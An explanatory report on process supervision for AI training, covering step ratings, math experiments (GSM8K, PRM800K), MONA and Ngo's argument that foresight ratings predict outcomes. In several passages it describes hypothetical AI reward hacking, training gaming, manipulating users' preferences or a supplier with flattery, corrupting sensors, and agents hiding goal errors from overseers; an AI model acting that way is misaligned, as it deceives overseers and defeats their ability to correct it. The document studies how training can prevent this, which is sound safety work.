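# Judging an AI's Intermediate Steps Before the Results Are Known

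## Process supervision and the problem of judging steps early

Process supervision is a way of training an AI system by rating the steps it takes toward a result. Outcome supervision, the usual alternative, rates only the result. A step can be a line of reasoning, an action or a whole stage of a project, and the rater can be a person or another AI system.

Suppose an AI agent has three days to design a part for an aircraft. On the first morning it proposes to email the company that supplies the bolts and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. A rater must score the proposal before the email is sent, and training will use the score to make such proposals more or less common. The question might save the project from a bolt that cracks under load, or it might waste a morning on a detail that no later decision depends on. The answer will probably be clear by the third day, but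 the rater has to judge on the first, without the hours of design work that led the agent to ask. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the sceptical 2023 essay that the bolt-supplier example comes from, argues that an audit would have to pick the one useful proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones, and that a rater could hardly do so without redoing a good part of the project.

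### Reward, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come after every action or only at the end. If the aircraft project's only reward comes when the part is tested, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the email gets no reward at the time, however good it is.

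Crediting the email takes a different quantity. The *value* of a situation is the total future reward expected from it, given how the agent will go on to act. Say that the agent, working as it usually does, would end up with a passing part 60 times in 100. The value of its present situation is then 0.60. If sending the email raises the chance to 0.63, the email has an *advantage* of 0.03: it is that much better than the agent's usual choice. In symbols,

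A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a there and carrying on as usual. Advantage depends on the agent as well as the action, since an email is worth little to an agent that will misread the reply. And nobody can observe 0.60 or 0.63 on the first morning. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts the confusion of reward with value at the head of a list of practical pitfalls. It is an easy mistake to make with step ratings, because a rating is a reward, paid at once, and it may or may not track value.

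Outcome supervision estimates advantage by repetition. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version. The model answers the same question 16 times, answer number i earns reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same advantage applies to every step in an answer, so training encourages a mistake that the model later fixed as much as it encourages the fix, and it discourages correct early steps along with the later mistake that made the answer wrong. These errors tend to average out over many samples, but that takes more computation. If the scores were accurate,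 scoring each step separately would immediately show where the work went wrong.

Scores also go wrong through *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by behavior the designers did not want. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical case of an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction, which could raise its score by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Training gaming* means behaving well in training only because the behavior is scored. It is defined by the agent's motive, so it may not show in any single action. A training gamer may propose exactly the email that a conscientious engineer would propose. The essay with the bolt supplier describes a similar case, in which a worker believes each time that the world will end just before an email goes out,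 and that the boss will then judge that email alone. The worker therefore has no stake in the project and cares only about how the next step looks.

### The case for rating steps

The best-known early argument for process supervision is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote in 2022 at Ought, then the developer of the AI research assistant Elicit. The essay places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other, an algorithm tunes the whole system at once for the best final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

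Part of their argument is that for some of the work people most want help with, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research, results arrive too late to train on or never arrive. A system that can learn only from results will therefore improve fastest at work with quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations. People already trust some work before they see how it turns out. Programmers expect an algorithm to work because they can reason about what each function does, and archaeologists date stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them.

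The other part is about safety. Nobody can write down a measure that fully separates what is good from what only seems good, so every outcome measure is a stand-in. A weak system can do little to exploit the difference, but a strong one will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score. Stuhlmüller and Byun reason that if training never uses outcomes, there is no outcome measure to game.

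Ought illustrates the spectrum with an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. A designer could train it on the company's returns, which selects for actions that "look good in hindsight". Or the designer could train it to imitate actions that look good "in foresight" to a human supervisor, who evaluates them thoroughly beforehand with the help of AI tools. This report calls a rating a *foresight rating* if the rater gives it without seeing what the step led to, and a *hindsight rating* if the rater gives it after seeing real or simulated consequences. Ought also describes a mixed adviser, in which a model that predicts long-term business results chooses among actions that look about equally good in foresight. This small concession to outcomes matters because it is not obvious where judging a step stops and predicting its outcome begins. The supervisor, too, presumably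 likes a product launch because it seems likely to sell.

The 2023 essay describes a version of foresight rating, which it credits to Holden Karnofsky, that would prevent gaming. The agent thinks in a closed environment, with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, until it proposes something to do in the outside world. In a small fraction of cases, the overseers freeze the work and rate the proposal without carrying it out. The training update then applies only to what the agent did since its previous step. Suppose a flattering phrase in the email to the supplier would also win a friend who later vouches for a weak part. Outcome supervision would reward the successful project and reinforce the flattery along with everything else, even if nobody had noticed it. Overseers give a foresight rating before the email goes out, so nothing the email brings about can raise it. Uesato and colleagues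 make the same point about the assistant and its users. An action can still shift people's preferences, but step ratings don't reward it for doing so. The alternative is to patch the outcome measure whenever someone catches the system tampering, which works only for tampering that people can detect.

The essay's author accepts that this removes one route to a dangerous agent, in which training reinforces small manipulations that no one saw. But training now favors proposals that look better to the rater than they are. The author also thinks the method would leave an advanced system unable to accomplish much, since it could act only on reasons a rater can appreciate. And the word "process" can mislead. Ought wanted steps small enough for people to follow, but Karnofsky's version allows five hours of inscrutable thinking before a one-line proposal. The rater who scores that line is, in a sense,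 scoring the outcome of those five hours.

Ought thought process-based systems were ahead at the time, because most systems in the world used little machine learning, and used it only for small, understandable steps. It left open which approach would prevail. In its essay, Ought conceded that almost any system does better on a given measure if the whole system is tuned for it, and that computer vision and language processing had both gone this way. There was also little evidence in 2022 about how step ratings affect a trained model, and the first such evidence came from school mathematics.

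### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, tested them on 1,319 problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong result. Among problems with a correct result, trace error is the share in which human raters found at least one faulty step. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to say how many masks he uses in two days. Its working includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but its final answer of 12 is correct.

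The most outcome-based method had the model write many solutions, kept those that ended in the right number, and trained the model on them. The simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. At test time each model produced 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a trained reward model chose among them. A reward model that scores steps is called a *process reward model*.

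| Training | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

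The two kinds of training produce similar results, and final answers require far less text to supply, a few tokens per question rather than hundreds. They differ in the reasoning behind the right answers, though the trace figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if a fault counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The corresponding range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

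To train the process reward model, the researchers showed human raters each problem with the model's full solution and a reference solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step said something false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before that mistake "correct" and the rest, including the mistake itself, "incorrect". This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The rating took some skill, and only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test. The researchers later discarded the data from four of those 21.

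On the training data, which mixed right and wrong final answers, the raters agreed 92% of the time about where the first mistake lay. In the evaluation, where every solution had the right final answer and the raters judged only whether the reasoning was sound throughout, they agreed 87% of the time. Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance, fell much more sharply, from 0.915 to 0.34. When nearly all solutions are sound, raters will mostly agree even by chance, and a κ of 0.34 at 87% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The figures for the training data and the evaluation are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong final answer usually goes back to a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle.

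Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the reward model trained on final answers matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. It had learned from *outcome-derived labels*, which marked every step in a solution "correct" if the solution ended in the right number, without anyone judging the step itself. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer, which would explain why it did so well as a training signal. They took the model that had imitated human solutions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, separately against each reward model. With the process reward model, the system wrote 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the one with the highest score, and trace error was 3.8%. With the reward model trained on final answers it was 3.4%, which is no real difference.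 Uesato and colleagues caution against generalizing this beyond mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In tasks where manipulation can produce the desired outcome, outcome-derived labels would mark the manipulative steps as correct.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) moved to harder problems and far more human labels. Their work at OpenAI, announced in May 2023, used MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and models built on GPT-4. They trained the reward model but kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. To test the reward model, they had it pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving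 mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), was a little imprecise in saying that the company had trained a model by rewarding each correct step, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the step scores. The experiment therefore could not show whether that model would have learned to exploit them.

The human raters in this study marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress toward the solution, so the scale mixed correctness with usefulness, even though a correct step may not be useful. Raters stopped at the first negative step. The process reward model learned to predict these marks, and its score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, and one doubtful step can lower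 the score sharply. The researchers released the labels as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The main comparison is not quite fair, because the reward model trained on final answers had about ten times as many solutions to learn from, while the process reward model had solutions chosen to be instructive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model stood in for the human raters and labeled identical sets of solutions in different ways. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the outcome labels came from the large model, which marked a right answer as incorrect if the reasoning was bad. They attribute the milder finding of Uesato and colleagues to scale, since in their own data too, a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of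 outcome labels. The advantage also held on recent exams in physics, chemistry and calculus, which are all subjects with definite answers.

Raters in both experiments had the correct answer. Those at DeepMind had a complete worked solution and could see where the model's own solution ended up, so their labels are hindsight ratings. OpenAI's raters did not get a reference solution, because the researchers feared it would bias them toward one route, but they did get the correct final answer to help them correct their own misunderstandings. The OpenAI researchers also chose most of the solutions because they were convincing and wrong. About 86% of the solutions in the dataset end in a wrong answer, so a rater had good reason to expect a mistake somewhere. None of this makes the labels inaccurate, since a false line of algebra is false whatever the final answer is. But because every rater had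 the answer, we can infer little from the 78.2% figure about how well people judge steps when no one knows the result.

### Beyond mathematics

Developers of reasoning models have since relied mainly on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that recent studies of reinforcement learning on checkable problems still reward the final answer almost exclusively.

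That choice suits problems with known answers. It doesn't help with the forecasts, policies and theories that Ought had in mind, for which there is also little evidence from step ratings. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents as they reason, observes that research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. In agent tasks, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that it must be estimated from eventual outcomes. If that is right, it is a problem for process supervision, whose appeal was that training need not look at outcomes. A competent rater can check a line of algebra without waiting for the final result, but it is unclear what the same rater could check about an email sent to a bolt supplier on the first morning of a three-day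 task. If the score is really a guess about how things will stand on the third day, it is also unclear how much of the case for rating steps remains.

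## Three things a step rating can measure

A rater could score the email to the bolt supplier for *validity* (whether the agent's reasons for sending it are sound), *conformity* (whether a careful engineer would send such an email at this stage) or *promise* (whether it makes a passing part more likely). The same email can score well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to score AI reasoning, notes that recent work on process reward models does not clearly separate models that score whether a step is correct from models that score whether it helps.

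### Validity

A step is valid if it follows from what came before it. Write s for the situation, which includes the task and all the steps so far, and a for the new step:

Valid(s, a) = 1 if a follows from s, and 0 if it does not.

A step can follow from earlier ones in a looser or a stricter sense. According to Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, researchers working on factual questions usually ask whether the earlier steps entail the new one, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics, they ask whether the calculation or deduction is correct. Lee and Hockenmaier also distinguish validity from *groundedness*, which is agreement with the information given. If a question states that Einstein died in 1955, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. Both checks compare the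 step with text that came before it, either the question or earlier steps, so "validity" can cover both.

Software can do some of this checking. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility. Such checks include recomputing the arithmetic, running the proof through a proof checker, and replaying the agent's tool calls. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, use checks of this kind to train agents. Their software picks an item out of a step, such as an equation or a citation, and compares it only with the records that the check needs. It doesn't estimate whether the agent will succeed, and the score doesn't depend on whether the final answer is labeled right or wrong. But passing a check establishes only the property it tests,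 so a citation can match its source exactly and still contribute nothing to the answer.

### Conformity

A step conforms if it follows a procedure that the rater endorses. If R(s) is the set of rules that apply in situation s, a simple measure is

Conf(s, a) = (number of rules in R(s) that a satisfies) / (number of rules in R(s)).

*FaithMed* (2026) trains medical reasoning models with scores of this type. Its rules fall into five groups: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. An AI grader checks the first step against the rules for asking a question, a search against the rules for acquiring evidence, and the final answer against the rules for assessment. After a search returns something, the next step must also appraise and apply it. The grader marks each rule as met or not met, and training favors steps that score higher than others taken at a similar point.

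A step can be valid and still break the rules. Under the instructions OpenAI published with *PRM800K*, raters mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to confirm it, even if it turns out to be right, because the model has not explained it well enough. A different rater might accept the same step, so conformity can be rated only after someone chooses a procedure. The procedure need not be a checklist. *Process Orientation*, an essay on managing software engineers, proposes judging employees by their decisions, such as whether to restructure a component now or how much to test it before release. The manager asks whether each decision was right given what the person knew at the time, and ignores how it turned out.

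### Promise

A step has promise if it makes success more likely. Formally, promise is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both terms are probabilities of success. In a written calculation, where nothing unpredictable happens between steps, promise is the probability of success after the step minus the probability before it.

Promise differs from Q, the chance of success after the step, because Q also reflects how good the position already was. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two half-finished solutions. One step lowers the stronger solution's chance of success by 0.05, and another raises the weaker solution's chance by 0.20. A search that keeps the step with the highest Q keeps the harmful one and drops the helpful one. Many step scores still measure Q. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*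 (2026), for instance, defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. Terms also vary between papers. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses "promise" for Q and "progress" for the advantage.

Xi and colleagues chose these quantities because they found correctness a poor fit for agents that browse the web. A click on the wrong button does little harm if the back button undoes it. An agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page and log in, which looks like a move away from the goal.

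Promise also depends on which solver continues from the step. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable solver succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a line that merely restates the question, so nearly every step scores about zero. The same happens with a very weak solver, which fails from almost anywhere. A correct step also scores zero if the agent was certain to take it, because it is no better than the agent's usual choice.

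### Five hard cases

The standards agree on most ordinary steps, such as a correct line of algebra that brings the solution closer. They disagree more often on steps like these:

| Case | Valid? | Conforms? | Has promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true but useless line in a proof | Yes | Yes, unless the rules forbid stalling | No |
| An error that later cancels out | No | No | Not if it cancels by luck |
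| A sound medical decision after which the patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A search that finds nothing but rules out an option | Hardly applies | Yes, if the rules call for checking | Yes |
| A dead end that was worth exploring | Yes | Yes, if the rules allow exploring | Yes, when the agent chose it |

A step can be correct but useless. OpenAI's instructions give the example of a model finding the last digit of 2^10000. The model lists the powers of 2 in order and notes each last digit. The early lines deserve the top rating because they reveal a pattern, but somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10 the rater should start marking lines as okay, since the model still hasn't pointed out that the digits repeat. The rater can't find that point by checking validity, because the line for 2^500 would be just as true as the line for 2^5.

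Suppose a model treats an hour as 50 minutes. Asked for half of 3 hours, it converts them to 150 minutes, takes half, and converts 75 minutes back to 1.5 hours, which is correct. The first conversion is false, but its promise on this problem is about zero because the model makes the opposite error every time it converts back. A careless slip that a later slip happens to cancel has negative promise, because most continuations from the first slip would end in a wrong answer, yet a label derived from the outcome would be "correct".

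Right answers with faulty reasoning are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, show that it matters which standard the labels follow. They labeled the same 860,000 samples in two ways. In one, an AI model judged whether each step was correct. In the other, a model produced *rollouts*, which are continuations from a given step to the end of the task, and the label depended on whether they reached the right answer. The researchers then trained a process reward model on each set of labels and gave both models two tests:

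| Training labels | Accuracy when picking one of 8 solutions | Score for locating the first error (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judgments of correctness | 65.3% | 46.5 |

Labels from human raters, on about 264,000 samples, gave the best error-finding score, 56.5, but the lowest accuracy of the three, 64.9%. The order reverses between the two tests, as one would expect if rollouts measure something closer to promise than to validity. However, the accuracy figures are all below the 66.2% from a simple majority vote, and they are too close together to be strong evidence, while the error-finding scores differ much more clearly.

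Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving with the usual treatment and a 90% chance with an operation. The surgeon reasons correctly from the test results, follows the guidelines and operates, but the patient is among the 10% who die. The decision was still good by all three standards, despite the outcome. Promise depends on the chances at the time of the decision, so a bad result doesn't refute it. *Process Orientation* makes the same point with a colleague's basketball advice to "judge the shot while the ball is in the air."

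**The empty search.** A machine has a fault in one of three components, each equally likely, and an agent may replace only one. If it guesses, as it usually does, it has a 1/3 chance of fixing the machine. Suppose that it first inspects one component. With probability 1/3 it finds the fault, and otherwise it must guess between the other two, so its chance of success is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

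The inspection has a promise of 1/3. Even if it finds nothing, the agent's chance still rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Validity applies mainly to the agent's subsequent conclusion that the component is sound, since the inspection itself makes no claim.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models rate the steps of tool-using agents, has labels that allow for such cases. A step gets +1 if, for example, it brings in information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty about the task. A reasonable step with little effect gets 0, so that agents do not lose points for necessary exploration. An empty search could get either label, depending on how plausible the rater found the option that the search ruled out.

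OpenAI's instructions let raters give the top rating to a step in a direction that eventually fails, as long as a smart person might reasonably have tried it and the failure was not immediately obvious. The stated reason is that the model should learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. How promising such an attempt is depends on that ability, because a detour does little harm if the agent notices and turns back, but may make it fail the whole task if it doesn't.

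If the detour contains a mistake, raters also need a rule for scoring the steps after it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only where the first error occurs, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous. *AgentProcessBench* gives −1 to every step that depends on the error until the agent corrects it or moves on to an independent part of the task. The correction can earn +1. Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that existing measures suit models that hesitate and backtrack at length, since a wrong step scores badly for both validity and usefulness even when the model later catches it.

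### What the rater knows

The surgeon's decision and the empty search look different before and after the event, so a rating also depends on how much the rater has seen. For the bolt email, there are roughly four possibilities:

- **Nothing after the step.** The rater has the agent's work up to the proposal, and the proposal itself.
- **The immediate response.** The rater also reads the supplier's reply.
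- **The whole trajectory.** The rater has a record of everything the agent did over the three days.
- **The final answer.** The rater knows whether the part passed its test or, in a mathematics problem, what the correct answer is.

Only the first gives a pure foresight rating. Even the supplier's reply adds a little hindsight, and that kind of evidence matters most in long agent tasks. The raters for *AgentProcessBench* work from the whole trajectory, and the raters in both mathematics experiments had the correct answer.

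The levels also overlap. A trajectory may reveal the result, because the last line of a mathematical solution is its answer, and a log that ends in three failed repairs leaves little doubt about the result of the final test. But a judge can have an answer key without seeing any of the agent's later steps. The aircraft project has no equivalent of an answer key, since a failed test shows that the part was bad but not whether the email was a mistake.

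General experience also gives raters some knowledge of outcomes. An engineer who has watched twenty projects fail over bad bolts has some idea of how such projects tend to end, even without seeing how the current one does. Similarly, the reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* scores a step without access to anything that comes later, but it was trained on sampled continuations of other solutions. Because raters can have more or less outcome knowledge, a claim that they worked without it should specify what they saw and what they had learned from.

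Extra knowledge should not affect a rating of validity, and it cannot affect the automatic checks of Xu and colleagues unless the checks use it. It does affect a rating of promise. A rater who scores the inspection of the machine beforehand should put the chance of success at 2/3, and one who knows the inspection found nothing should put it at 1/2. If the agent then guesses wrong, a rater who scores by the result will give 0. None of the three has made an error, but the 0 reflects the agent's bad luck as well as the quality of its decision to inspect.

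### Progress and prediction

A rater can judge a step's validity and conformity as soon as the agent takes it, without predicting how the task will turn out. But an agent can satisfy both and make no progress. Uesato and colleagues explain that a system that picks the step with the best correctness score will typically pick the one least likely to introduce a mistake, such as restating the question. Their own system had to stop after 15 steps, which limited how long it could stall. Lightman and colleagues encountered the problem in the first phase of their data collection, when solutions could get stuck in an endless series of neutral steps. A rater judging validity can also reject steps that help. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and that step rewards should therefore measure progress.

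A designer could add a rule against stalling to the procedure, as OpenAI did. The rater then has to decide what counts as stalling, which is a question about promise and may be hard to answer consistently. In *PRO-Step*, an AI model labeled the steps of a system that searches for documents, and a leading model rechecked a sample of the labels. The two models agreed closely on final answers (Cohen's κ of 0.82), less on searches (0.52), and only slightly on whether a piece of reasoning supplied new and useful information (0.12). The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, but *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of the question.

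Rating steps by promise does select for progress, but promise is by definition about the future. In a small enough problem, the rater can look up the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is a good one, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. A rater with a list of solutions can confirm this without predicting anything, though the list already contains the outcomes. No such list exists for the aircraft part, so the rater must either continue the project from the email, perhaps many times, or estimate what would happen.

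*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of promise. In its training method, an overseer rewards each action according to how much it seems to improve the agent's future prospects, and must do so without observing the action's actual consequences. This rating is explicitly a forecast, made at the first level of knowledge. It is disputed whether ratings of validity and conformity are implicitly forecasts too.

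### Where procedures come from

A rating for conformity may depend indirectly on outcomes, since people usually endorse a procedure because it has worked. *Process Orientation* stresses that a process is good only if it produces good outcomes. The manager it describes ignores the result of any single decision but studies results in general to learn which ways of deciding work best. In one of the essay's examples, a company notices that bad code causes trouble later, so it starts to insist on prompt code reviews. A programmer who then keeps putting reviews off is probably deciding badly, however the code turns out.

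This seems right about many procedures, including most in medicine, but it matters that the outcomes are one step removed from the work being rated. The outcomes behind the rule come from other people's code and were known before the programmer made any decision. Likewise, flattering phrases in the bolt email can't improve the track record of the procedure the rater uses to judge it. This protection weakens if developers keep revising the procedure based on the trained agent's own results. A habit that makes those results look better than they are could then affect the rules in the same way as under outcome supervision, though more slowly.

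A procedure that works well on average can also fail in a particular case. *Process Orientation* criticizes the United States for still not having approved AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine when the European Union already knew it was safe and effective, and attributes the delay to a written procedure with no good way to speed up. A rater who scored only conformity to the procedure would have approved of the delay.

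Some procedures can be justified without a track record. A poker player who works out the pot odds compares the price of staying in a hand with the chance of winning it, and arithmetic justifies the comparison even for someone who has never played. Ought had in mind forecasts over decades and policy decisions, where results arrive too late to show which procedure works. A rater would have to endorse a procedure on similar grounds, or borrow one from a field where results come sooner and hope that it also works here.

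## The argument that step ratings are predictions of outcomes

In a 2020 essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that foresight ratings still depend on outcomes. Ratings can train a competent agent only if they are higher for steps that lead to good results. The rater has not seen those results and has to predict them, so the rating is the rater's estimate of the step's value. Ngo thought that replacing observed outcomes with predicted ones makes training much harder and has no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, disagreed in a long exchange of comments, and the two eventually agreed on what exactly their disagreement was.

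### Approval-directed agents

Ngo had several proposals in mind, including one that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2014. Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent *approval-directed*, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses actions for the results it expects. In a game of chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can do.

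Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such an agent to fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do its work halfheartedly, and somebody will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who would correct it.

In a follow-up about a year later, Christiano added that actions are easier to judge than outcomes. People might have to settle what kind of society they want before they can say how good a whole future is, but to judge an action they only need to know what the agent knows. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the rater doesn't have to find out where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to contain it given the agent's evidence. That would still be hard for someone rating the email to the bolt supplier.

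Christiano's advice on how Hugh should rate actions is mostly about consequences. Hugh should give a higher rating to an action he expects to have better consequences, and the ratings also have to reflect how much better those consequences are. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. The second scale works because the gaps between the ratings match the gaps between the consequences, which makes Hugh's approval very close to an estimate of value.

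### Ngo's premises

Ngo considers training that reinforces each action only by the reward for that action, an arrangement he calls *myopic*, or short-sighted. The agent's thoughts count as part of the action, so the rater can judge those too. His argument runs as follows:

1. Each step earns only its own rating. Nothing that happens later adds to the score of an earlier step.
2. The agent will therefore become competent at long tasks only if the ratings favor steps that lead to good results much later.
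3. The rater gives each rating before those results exist.
4. So the rater has to predict the results, and the rating is an estimate of the step's value.

The first and third premises are true by definition for foresight ratings. The second is hard to dispute, since an agent rated on something unrelated to results would have no reason to get good at the task. The conclusion needs a little more support, because a rater could favor steps that lead to good results without thinking about results, for instance by following a rule that happens to pick out those steps. Much of Shah's case depends on this possibility.

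If the conclusion holds, the rater has a very hard job because, as Ngo points out, they have to foresee every mechanism the agent is meant to learn. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo with a simple reward for winning. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues accept the example, and say that a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their own method. That move initially looked like a blunder to top players.

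Ngo also used an email as an example. With a foresight rating, the supervisor has to judge the email before seeing its results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give it zero at first and reward the agent later, when a reply shows how good the email was. The training algorithm then passes some of that reward back to the decision to send it. Similarly, a supervisor can judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction, and a startup idea better after somebody has tried it.

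He conceded that any feedback on plans that take years or decades will involve prediction, because nobody can wait for the results. He also conceded that the handicap matters less for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. And a rater can sometimes tell immediately that an agent is having the wrong kind of thoughts, such as planning to manipulate someone. Later evidence helps even there, because if the agent's plan changes a lot once the supervisor starts paying attention, the original plan was probably manipulative. These concessions cover much of the work for which Ought wanted process supervision, but they exclude most of what agents do day to day, where results arrive within minutes or weeks.

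Later in 2020, Ngo co-authored *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In its experiments, the approval signal was literally a value estimate, produced by a neural network trained to estimate Q. The paper notes that human evaluation would provide the signal in real tasks. Using a network is convenient for a simulation, but it isn't evidence that people rate steps by estimating their value.

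### Turning approval into reward

The formal version of the argument starts from a rater's approval M(s, a) of action a in situation s. Let s' be the next situation and a' an action available there. Ngo observes that an ordinary reinforcement learner, one that maximizes its total reward over the whole task, would have the same best policy as an agent maximizing M at each step if its reward were

R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) − γ max M(s', a').

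The maximum is over all actions a' available in s'. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. For the last step, nothing is subtracted.

In a two-day version of the aircraft project with γ = 1, the agent either emails the supplier or starts drawing on the first day, and it chooses a bolt on the second. The first two columns of numbers below are a rater's approvals, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

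| Plan | Approval, day 1 | Approval, day 2 | Reward, day 1 | Reward, day 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, then use the reply | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Email, then ignore the reply | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Draw, then choose a standard bolt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Draw, then choose a custom bolt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

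An agent that maximizes approval one day at a time sends the email, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6, and then uses the reply, because 0.8 is higher than 0.3. An agent that maximizes total reward follows the same plan, because it has the highest total. The email has a lower immediate reward than drawing, but it makes the later 0.8 possible. The highest total the agent can get by starting with each step also equals that step's approval, 0.7 for the email and 0.6 for drawing.

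For every set of approvals M, there is a reward for which M is the Q of the best possible policy. In reinforcement learning, an action's Q under that policy equals the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q in the next situation. The formula comes from replacing Q with M in this equation and solving for the reward.

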